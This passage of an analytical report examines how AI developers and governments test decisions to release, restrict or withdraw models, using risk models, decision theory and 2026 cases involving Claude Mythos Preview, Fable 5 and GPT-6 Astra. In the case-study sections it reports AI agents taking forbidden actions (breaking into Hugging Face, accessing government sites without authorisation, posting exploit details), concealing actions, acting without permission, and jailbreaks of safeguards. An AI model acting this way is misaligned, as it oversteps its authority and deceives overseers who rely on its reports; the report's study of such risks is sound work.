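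These comparisons deserve caution too. If simulated experts understate quantities, they also understate how much of the increase comes from extra attackers and attempts. In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage, the expected damage fell when attackers gained AI. SaferAI attributes this partly to the simulated experts' belief that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those they had been shown for attacks without AI. Trimming a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

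Publishing the numbers is still useful. Murray and colleagues argue that if someone predicts damage will rise tenfold, the prediction can be compared with what happens, while a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

### Errors that changing the inputs cannot reveal

All these methods assume that the model has the right structure. If the model leaves out a type of attack, varying its existing inputs will not reveal the omission. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such problems. They suggested that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk, because any set of scenarios covers only part of it.

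That holds for the total damage in SaferAI's models but not necessarily for the effect of AI. SaferAI chose scenarios that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to become worse with AI. The nine scenarios together cause less damage than all cyberattacks do, but the average increase across them may be larger than the increase in cybercrime as a whole.

A model of the right scenario can also include the wrong steps. SaferAI's ransomware model requires the criminals to steal the data and encrypt it. The researchers note that Cl0p, a ransomware group, increasingly just steals data and threatens to publish it. In the model, such an attack fails if the encryption doesn't work. Removing the encryption step would raise the estimated chance of success without AI from 6.4% to 8%. The change is small here, but an analyst who varied that step's probability only within SaferAI's range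 of 60% to 90% would have missed it.

Dependencies between inputs are a larger problem. Touzet and colleagues observe that published risk estimates tend to overlook them, and Jackson and colleagues think the usual assumption of independence is rarely justified for AI. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so several steps of an attack become easier together. If the logarithms of the four ransomware factors had pairwise correlations of 0.5, the 200-fold range would grow to about 3,600-fold. These dependencies are hard to model properly because ten inputs have 45 pairwise correlations, and analysts have little evidence for any of them.

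Most risk models also describe a single moment, but attackers and defenders respond to each other. SaferAI left out new defences because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Its estimates could be too high if firms improve their security quickly, or too low if criminals move to targets or methods that the scenarios don't include.

AI-simulated experts introduce another risk, which Jackson and colleagues call circularity. The estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger they are supposed to measure. A blind spot in the training data would affect every simulated expert at once, and comparing several models would help only if their blind spots differed. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers.

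The workshop's main remedy is to build several risk models with different structures. If their results agree, the conclusion depends less on any one set of assumptions, and if they disagree, the analyst learns which assumption matters. Jackson and colleagues add that models can be useful even when their results agree only on a ranking, such as which safeguard prevents the most harm. A ranking is enough to choose between safeguards of similar cost, but not to make a release decision, which depends on whether the harm exceeds a limit or a benefit.

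They also suggest testing whether a model's ranking of its inputs stays the same when different experts supply the estimates. A change in the ranking is a warning, but a stable ranking shows only that the model is consistent. A better check is to compare parts of the model with experimental results, such as those from trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers.

### How much analysis a decision needs

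In 1996, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described six levels at which analysts can treat uncertainty:

- Level 0: identify what could go wrong, without estimating how likely it is
- Level 1: assume the worst case
- Level 2: use a plausible upper bound
- Level 3: use central estimates
- Level 4: calculate the probability of each size of loss, as a single curve
- Level 5: draw several such curves, to show uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

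A higher level takes more work, and a developer can stop at level 1 if even the worst case would cost less than the benefit of release. But a worst-case analysis can't test a decision to restrict a model, because it nearly always supports restriction. In the invented example, setting all three inputs to the top of their intervals gives $30 billion of damage a year, but it doesn't show that the developer has a 17% chance of being wrong.

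SaferAI's models include part of level 5 but not all of level 4. They show how uncertain the experts are about average yearly damage, but not how likely a single year is to be far worse than average. SaferAI acknowledges that rare, very large attacks may account for much of the expected harm, and that decision-makers may want to know the probability that losses will exceed a given amount.

At Level 5, a developer can also include structural error by repeating the calculation for each credible version of the model. The table shows these calculations for the invented decision to restrict.

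| Version of the model | Chance that restricting was wrong |
|---|---|
| Original | 17% |
| Defenders adapt and halve the chance of success | 38% |
| A missing type of attack adds $300 million a year | Below 2% |

More precise estimates of the three original inputs would not show which version is right. A developer that thinks the second version is plausible should therefore find out how quickly firms can improve their defences before paying for a better estimate of the damage per attack.

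## When several developers each make the decision

The tests so far treat a deployment decision as one developer's choice. If several developers have models with the same dangerous ability, the danger stays contained only while all of them withhold their models, so the outcome depends on the developer with the lowest risk estimate. A similar problem arises when a single company compares several access levels, because the level that looks best is often one whose harm the company has underestimated.

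### The most optimistic developer decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the problem with a simple model. N people can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want the common good, and each estimates the action's value with an independent random error. If p is the chance that a harmful action looks beneficial to any one of them, then:

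chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, the landowner who did, expected them to do little harm, but they became a major pest. The winner's curse in auctions has the same structure, since the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. As a group gets larger, its average estimate becomes more accurate, but its highest estimate moves further from the truth.

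Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to release a model that would add two percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. Each will release it if they estimate that it adds less than one point. Their estimates have independent lognormal errors with an error factor of 3, so each developer has a 15% chance of estimating less than half the true value and releasing the model (see the entry for a break-even factor of 2 in the earlier table of reversal chances). The chance that all five withhold it is 0.85⁵, or 44%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 56%.

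With an error factor of 10, each developer has a 31% chance of releasing the model, and the chance that at least one does is 84%.

| Developers able to release | Error factor 3 | Error factor 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 31% |
| 2 | 28% | 52% |
| 5 | 56% | 84% |
| 10 | 80% | 98% |

Overestimates of risk hardly matter. If the model added only half a point, the chance that all five developers would wrongly withhold it would be 0.3% at an error factor of 10, and far lower at a factor of 3.

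The example assumes that all five developers have the same limit. If one of them accepts twice as much risk as the others, it will release this model half the time, whatever the error factor. The chance that at least one developer releases it then rises to 74% or 89%, depending on the error factor.

### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Real developers read the same studies and consult many of the same experts, so their errors are not independent. The next table gives the chance that the five developers release the model under different ways of deciding, both when their errors are independent and when the logarithms of each pair of errors have a correlation of 0.5.

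| Who decides | Error factor 3, independent | Error factor 3, correlated | Error factor 10, independent | Error factor 10, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 15% | 15% | 31% | 31% |
| Any of the five | 56% | 40% | 84% | 65% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| All five, using their average estimate (on a logarithmic scale) | 1% | 9% | 13% | 26% |

The curse is weaker when developers' errors are correlated, since five developers who make the same mistake behave like one. But correlation also removes most of the benefit of pooling their estimates. Errors may be becoming more correlated among developers who rely on AI models to estimate risks. Kauk found that the standard deviation of language models' estimates of existential risk fell from 5.5 percentage points among older models to 3.4 among newer ones, while release date had no clear effect on the size of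 the estimates.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing evidence first, but developers may be unable to, because some of it is commercially secret and some would help attackers. People can also still disagree after seeing the same facts.

Another of their remedies needs no communication between developers. A developer's restraint matters only if everyone else withholds, so it should estimate the risk as if the others had all examined their own evidence and decided against release. Suppose it initially thinks the true risk is equally likely to be twice or half the limit, and that errors are independent with a factor of 10. An estimate will be above the limit 69% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second, so each verdict shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.2. If there are four other developers, its own verdict in favour of release cancels one of their four against, and the remaining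 three make the odds about 11 to 1 that the risk is twice the limit. It should therefore withhold the model even though its own estimate was below the limit. This reasoning fails if the others are withholding for some other reason, such as an unfinished product.

A cruder approach is for each developer to use a stricter limit. In the example with independent errors, the five developers would have to divide their limits by 1.7 at an error factor of 3, or by 3.9 at a factor of 10, to bring the chance of release back down to that of a single developer. They would lose little by doing so, because if the model's true risk were half the original limit, at least one of them would still release it 99% of the time at a factor of 3 and 85% of the time at a factor of 10.

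Giving every developer a veto would cause the opposite error, blocking acceptable models too often. At least one of the five would object to that same acceptable model 56% or 84% of the time under the original limit. A majority vote avoids both errors, but developers have to agree to hold the vote and follow its result.

Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that progress has often come from people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people who succeeded by defying their peers may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much. The objection is stronger for a hosted service, which a developer can withdraw, than for published weights.

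### Why the best-looking access level disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even when every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high.

Suppose a developer estimates the yearly net benefit of three access levels, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $100 million. The table uses the figures from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper.

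| True net benefits ($ million) | Average overstatement of the chosen level ($ million) | Chance of choosing the best level |
|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200 | 85 | All equally good |
| 100, 200, 300 | 54 | 73% |
| 0, 200, 400 | 21 | 92% |

The middle overstatement in the original paper was equivalent to $22 million, so the problem is more persistent than it first appeared. Errors in the estimates for different access levels are probably correlated, because the estimates share inputs such as the number of attackers. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the $85 million to $60 million.

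Unequal errors are a bigger concern for release decisions, because the harm from publishing weights is harder to estimate than the harm from a hosted service. Suppose both options are worth $200 million, but the developer's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $50 million for the service and $200 million for the weights. Each option looks better half the time. When the service looks better, its estimate is about $10 million too high on average. When publishing the weights looks better, that estimate is about $155 million too high. The developer is therefore most likely to be badly wrong when it chooses to publish the weights, which it can't reverse.

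Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by combining it with a prior expectation, giving less weight to noisier estimates. If the developer expected each option to be worth $200 million, with a standard deviation of $100 million, it should move the service's estimate 20% of the way towards $200 million and the weights' estimate 80%. The service's estimate would fall from $300 million to $280 million and the weights' from $500 million to $260 million, making the service the better option. The prior is a judgement, so the developer should choose it before seeing the estimates. It should also make this correction before calculating a break-even factor, because an inflated net benefit makes the decision look more robust than it is.

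### When a head start for defenders is worth the delay

One access decision is how long to restrict a model to vetted defenders before releasing it to the public. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model this as a game in which a laboratory moves first. It can release a model to everyone at once, give defenders a head start of as many weeks as it chooses, or withhold the model from both defenders and attackers. The two sides then race to find software flaws. Defenders have to build, test and ship a fix, then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit.

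In this game, giving both sides a better model barely changes defenders' losses and makes attacks more frequent. Giving defenders a head start helps because they have the new model while attackers still have the old one.

Each week of delay also costs the laboratory. No public data show how much, so Landolt and colleagues varied the weekly cost from zero to half the damage attackers do in a week by exploiting a completely unpatched flaw. They also varied what defenders pay for each action. For a hypothetical improvement in capability, an intermediate head start was best only within a range of delay costs, and it shortened in steps as delay became more expensive.

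They then examined the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at exploiting flaws. Some head start was better than none at every delay cost they examined for this case, and only the best length changed. When a week of delay cost 5% of a week's damage, the best head start was 12 weeks with one flaw to fix and 24 weeks with two.

By their figures, the 24-week head start saves defenders the equivalent of 3.48 weeks of damage, while the loss from delay is equivalent to 1.2 weeks (24 × 0.05). The head start is therefore better than immediate release unless the weekly loss from delay is more than 2.9 times the assumed 0.05. A shorter head start could still be better than immediate release if that estimate were further off.

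Landolt and colleagues also varied the models' capabilities at random, and a head start was best in 80% to 95% of the draws for each of four successive model upgrades. These percentages probably overstate how robust the choice is, because the capability figures came from five simulated experts that all ran on GPT-5.1, and the draws reflected only the disagreement among them.

The game also has just one laboratory, so attackers can't get a comparable model from a rival during the head start. Commey includes that possibility in a formula for the chance that defenders deploy protection in time:

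chance = d ÷ (d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s) × t))

Here d is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the yearly rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and t is the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative rates (d = 2.5 and s = 0.95), a 24-week head start works 58% of the time. If rivals' releases cut the attackers' average wait from about a year to three months, s becomes 4 and the chance of success falls to 37%. A longer head start would hardly help, because the chance can't exceed 38% at those rates.

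### When a rival's release lowers the risk of one's own

Once a rival has released a comparable model, a developer can argue that releasing its own adds little risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to some version of this comparison.

The argument is sound in principle, since a decision should depend on the harm it would add. Suppose the model in the five-developer example would add two percentage points if nobody else had released one like it. A rival then publishes similar weights, and the developer estimates that 80% of the attackers who would have used its model could do just as well with the rival's. By that estimate, its release would add only 0.4 points, within the limit of one. But if the true share is below 50%, the release would add more than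 one point and exceed the limit.

For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for the total risk to stay the same:

- attackers know about the rival's model and what it can do
- they can switch to it easily
- they gain nothing from using both models together

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may know only the more famous model, or may be unable to run downloadable weights. In the example, if combining the two models gave attackers another 0.6 points, the developer's release would reach the limit even if the 80% estimate were correct.

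The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second model with the same flaw harms additional users. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about loss of control, where releasing two models that each carry a 1% risk, instead of one, could roughly double the total risk.

Even for misuse, how quickly skilled attackers can find substitutes is only one factor in the decision. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 25% of cases when skilled attackers were slowest to find substitutes and in 13% when they were fastest. The level of casual misuse made a larger difference, raising that share from 3% to 38%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in 32% of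 all cases with wider ranges for every input and in 8% with narrower ones.

A developer also has to know how capable and how well protected the rival's model is. It can test downloadable weights, but for a hosted model it may have to rely on the rival's public claims. The developer also has a commercial reason to conclude that the rival is careless. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers have no common baseline. Two developers could each use the other's model to justify weaker safeguards.

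A developer therefore has the strongest case for discounting its own risk when the danger is misuse, the rival's weights are already public, and it has tested the rival's model and found it about as capable as its own. The case is weakest when the rival has not yet released anything, because all five developers could then justify a release by expecting another to go first.

Fear of a rival can also push a cautious developer to move first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this as a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. In the model, a developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's becomes more willing to deploy early as its estimate of the possible catastrophe rises. A risk threshold is supposed to have the opposite effect, delaying release when estimated risk is higher.

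Anthropic has committed to delaying development and deployment of a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The decision therefore depends on estimates of both the lead and the risk. If Anthropic thinks rivals are three months behind when they are a year behind, it could release a model that it would have held back under its policy if it had estimated the lead correctly.

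## Testing real decisions to restrict or withdraw models

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government each restricted or withdrew leading AI models. None published a probability of serious harm or an expected loss to support its decision, so outsiders can't calculate a break-even factor for any of them. But the published test results and explanations show which errors could have mattered, and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra they allow a rough test of the safeguards.

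### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On 7 April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. It made this decision without applying a written rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

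Anthropic's reason was that the model could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, in every attempt. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network, which outside testers thought would take an expert over ten hours. However, it failed against a simulated industrial network.

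To estimate expected harm from these results, Anthropic would also have needed the inputs in SaferAI's models, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. For other catastrophic risks, Anthropic gave verbal estimates such as "very low but not negligible", which could mean 1 in 1,000 a year to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another.

Anthropic restricted Mythos, so correcting an error in its risk estimate could have reversed the decision only if the estimate was too high. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gives some reason to think it might have been. The paper found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear whether the model was better at finding them in practice.

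Suppose Anthropic had assumed that the model would triple attackers' success at both steps, making harm nine times as high. If the model actually tripled only their success at exploiting flaws, harm would be three times as high. Anthropic would have estimated an 800% increase over the baseline when the true increase was 200%, overestimating the added harm by a factor of four. Nobody outside the company can tell whether an error of that size would have changed the decision.

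On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had described a similar plan in April, saying that in general releases it would block prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, and usually also high-risk work with legitimate uses, such as developing exploits. With Mythos Preview's partners, it had monitored both kinds of use but did not block them.

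Anthropic could therefore release Fable 5 without lowering its estimate of how dangerous the unprotected model was. But the decision to release it also depended on an uncertain estimate of how much of that risk the safeguards would remove. In a hypothetical example, a developer estimates that an unprotected model would add three percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious attack, and its limit is one point. Restricting the model is right unless the estimate is at least three times too high. If the developer expects safeguards to remove 80% of the risk, it estimates that a release would add only 0.6 points. The release would exceed the limit if the true figure were more than about 1.7 times that estimate. It would add 1.2 points, for instance, if the safeguards removed only 60% of the risk.

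The vetted partners had a head start of nine weeks, somewhat shorter than the 12 weeks that Landolt and colleagues found best in one of their cases for this model. The head start may have lasted longer in practice, because the safeguards on Fable 5 kept the public from using some of its abilities.

Anthropic also documented one underestimate of risk. On 24 February, after a 24-hour review, it gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. Early versions later took reckless actions, such as posting details of an exploit on public websites, and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic wrote that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first deployed them internally. It could still change the training, and it credits those changes with reducing the problem.

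### An export order without a public estimate

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic presumably did this because it couldn't reliably tell users' nationalities.

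The government did not disclose the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities". *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter, which Reuters obtained, warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The technology site All Things How reported that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos appeared to have triggered the order. If so, the government was reacting to doubts about the safeguards on which the June release depended.

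Calculating a break-even factor requires a probability, a size of harm and a cost, as well as a harmful use and a group of possible attackers. Officials could easily have underestimated the cost here, because the order affected far more people than its wording suggested. Suppose they expected cutting off foreign users to prevent $3 billion of harm a year at a cost of $1 billion. The break-even factor would be 3, meaning the order would stop being worthwhile if they had overestimated the harm by more than three times. If American users also lost $1 billion of benefits, the factor would fall to 1.5.

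Anthropic disagreed with the government's handling of the matter, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. The government first allowed access for specific trusted partners. It then told Anthropic in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and the models returned on 1 July. Without published risk estimates from when the controls were imposed and lifted, outsiders can't tell whether officials had come to think the risk was lower.

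A developer that expects to control its own release also has to allow for government intervention. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the LEAP panel that closed two days before the June order, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. The order didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already public. Later that month, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners before any wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

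### GPT-6 Astra and its access terms

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a written safeguard requirement that applied to Astra. Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets, so the rating relied heavily on OpenAI's internal work.

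Later evidence supports the rating. On 1 December, the UK's AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, without help. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI turned the safeguards off, so its results don't show whether OpenAI was right to release GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September with safeguards in place.

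OpenAI reserved the most sensitive cyber work for vetted users through a programme called Daybreak. At first, only a handful of partners had full access, according to Fortune (2026). One form of this access, Daybreak Blue, makes a large difference to what Astra will do:

| Task | Completed with ordinary access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
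| Simulating attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

If harm is proportional to the number of exploits completed, one attacker who gets into Daybreak Blue adds as much risk as 38 equally active attackers with ordinary access. The decision therefore depends on how often the vetting fails, and OpenAI gives no estimate of that. Fortune also reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive cyber tools a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to expand the programme.

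The harm estimate is similarly incomplete. OpenAI lists three scenarios but gives no probability for any of them: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at financial institutions with "multibillion-dollar consequences". A $5 billion loss would fit the third scenario, but a loss would have to be at least $100 billion, 20 times as much, to reasonably meet the framework's dollar definition of severe harm.

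### A rough test of Astra's safeguards

Although the total risk is unknown, one can compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged safe enough to release. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while Sol refused 59%. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by a factor of 4.8.

If risk is proportional both to this share and to how much a model helps an attacker once a request gets through, Astra is riskier than Sol only if it helps attackers more than 4.8 times as much. The test results in the system card differ widely on how much more it helps.

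| Test | Sol | Astra | Astra ÷ Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step attacks, average success (Irregular) | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |
| Attacks on real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | 2.5 |
| Breaking software that isolates programs or parses files (OpenAI) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 10 |

The first two results suggest that Astra's stronger refusals more than offset its greater ability, but the third suggests the opposite. Astra also compares less favorably with Sol if attackers can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, an attacker would get at least one harmful request past Astra 59% of the time and past Sol 99.5% of the time. Astra's improvement over Sol shrinks from a factor of 4.8 to 1.7, which is smaller than any of the increases in the table.

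OpenAI also uses monitors that block harmful answers and bans accounts that repeatedly misuse its models, so ten attempts may be harder to make than this calculation assumes. But it built some of its jailbreak tests by attacking earlier models, which would exaggerate Astra's improvement if the two refusal rates came from such tests. The comparison shows that a judgement about repeated attempts could reverse the result without any change in the capability scores, but it is too crude to show that the release was wrong.

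OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. In OpenAI's later simulation of that test, Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. Zero attempts in 100 runs, for example, would rule out only rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI warns that a lack of failures in tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

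### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls this a delay, while *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI had dropped a release planned for October and would work on later models instead.

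Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", but these accounts give neither the bar nor the model's scores. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, supported the decision but noted that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

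Taken literally, Jain's words suggest that slightly better test results would have led to a release. But a model that narrowly fails a test can still be much more dangerous than its predecessor. In the April system card, Anthropic explained why Mythos Preview was both its best-aligned model (the one that most reliably behaved as intended) and probably the one whose misbehavior posed the most risk. People give a more capable model harder tasks and supervise it less, so its rare failures can do more damage. If a model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much harm each time, the expected harm is 1.5 times as high.

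GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable and also misbehaved more. Both changes would increase the expected harm, so the decision to withhold it may have been more robust than Jain's words suggest. Users also lost relatively little, because they still had GPT-6 Astra.

By the same reasoning, the decision to release GPT-6 Astra looks less well supported. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If flags reflect real incidents, Astra's expected harm is lower than Sol's only if its incidents do, on average, less than about twice as much damage as Sol's.

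### Why the decisions changed

A reversal is evidence of a mistaken risk estimate only if a new estimate caused the reversal. The table gives the most likely reason for each reversal.

| Change | What is known about the reason |
|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, then releases Fable 5 | New safeguards |
| The US suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifts the order | No public explanation in terms of estimates or safeguards |
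| OpenAI delays Astra, then releases it | Stronger safeguards, although its capability rating had risen |
| OpenAI plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, then holds it back | New test results, possibly with a stricter standard |

Astra is the clearest case. By the time of the release, OpenAI had become more confident that the model was dangerous, but it judged the new safeguards sufficient.

The test results are enough to explain OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but its standards could also have become stricter for either of two reasons. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents accessed government websites without authorisation, and it announced the Astra decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Outsiders can't rule out stricter standards without knowing whether the same scores would have passed in August.

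Differences between companies are equally hard to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI paused some work while Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue. Anthropic may have had safer models, estimated the same risk to be lower, or been willing to accept more of it.

A developer with written records can check whether a new risk estimate or a new risk limit reversed its decision by changing one at a time. Suppose that between August and September its limit on added risk fell from 1 percentage point to 0.5, while its estimate rose from 0.4 to 0.7. The August limit would have allowed the release even with the September estimate, and the September limit would have allowed it with the August estimate, so the reversal required both changes. A developer that published only the final decision could attribute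 the reversal entirely to new evidence.

### Why later attacks don't settle the question

Once a restriction is in place, no one can observe what would have happened without it. If no serious attack follows, the restriction may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary.

A short period without an attack is weak evidence that the risk was low. If a full public release of Mythos Preview in April would have created a 50% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, there would still have been an 89% chance of no such attack in the nine weeks before Fable 5's release. If the yearly chance were 10%, the chance of no attack in those nine weeks would have been 98%.

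An increase in attacks is also hard to interpret. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, when Astra was released. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

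The timing alone therefore doesn't show that Astra caused the attacks. Attacks using other developers' open models would have happened without it, so they don't count towards its marginal risk. Attacks using resold access could count, but investigators would have to find out which models the attackers used. The attacks also differ from those in the definition of Critical, which concerns well-protected targets. OpenAI could have been right about Astra's most dangerous abilities and still have missed most of the harm AI was causing that autumn.

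Even a precise count of attacks would leave most of the uncertainty about how many a model's release caused. Suppose attacks rise from 100 a month to 150 after a release. If they would have reached 145 without it, the release caused five a month. If they would have reached only 110, it caused 40 a month, eight times as many.

Replaying an incident under different conditions can test whether a particular safeguard would have prevented it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off its normal safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. Such tests give better evidence about a single safeguard than a count of later attacks, but they can't show how attackers would have adapted. This test also wasn't independent, because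 OpenAI was testing its own product.

### The case for publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most of companies' claims about safety are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, is mainly concerned with humans losing control of AI. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can judge the risk for themselves.

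She gives three reasons for publication. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Publication also lets outside scientists take part. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from faster progress than company employees would. Finally, when investigators show their evidence and methods, readers can tell if they are incompetent or too friendly to the company.

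Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, welcomed the GPT-6.1 decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such choices. A regulator with confidential access could provide some of this without publication, but Cotra's third argument would then apply to the regulator, because outsiders could not check its judgement.

The main objection to publishing evidence about misuse is that some of it would help attackers. OpenAI withholds details of its biological scenarios and of unpatched flaws for this reason, and its full report on Astra's safeguards is internal. Cotra accepts that investigators sometimes have to leave things out. METR's published report, for example, included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

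This objection is much weaker against publishing the numbers needed for a break-even test. An attacker would learn little from OpenAI's limit on added risk, its estimate of how often vetting fails or the range around that estimate. A company might still object that the figures would look more certain than they are, or that critics would hold it to a guess. Those are reasons to publish wide ranges and explain them, since the company must make some judgement about the same quantities before deciding that its safeguards are sufficient.

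A published probability would not be enough for Cotra, because readers would still have to trust the judgement behind it. They would also need the test results and the assumptions that connect those results to harm. For instance, if OpenAI published its estimate of how many attempts an attacker can make before losing an account, outsiders could use that number instead of the ten attempts assumed in the comparison with Sol and see whether Astra's stronger refusals still outweigh its greater ability.

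## Choosing when the decision does not survive the test

If a plausible error would reverse a decision, the developer has four main responses. It can collect more evidence, apply a safety margin, choose a form of access it can later reverse, or make the decision that would leave it least badly off if it is wrong. Collecting evidence comes first because it is the only response that reduces the error itself. But studies take time, and many can't change the decision.

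### What perfect information would be worth

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from learning the uncertain quantities before choosing. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the standard formula, which in words is:

EVPI = average value of choosing after learning the truth − value of the best choice now

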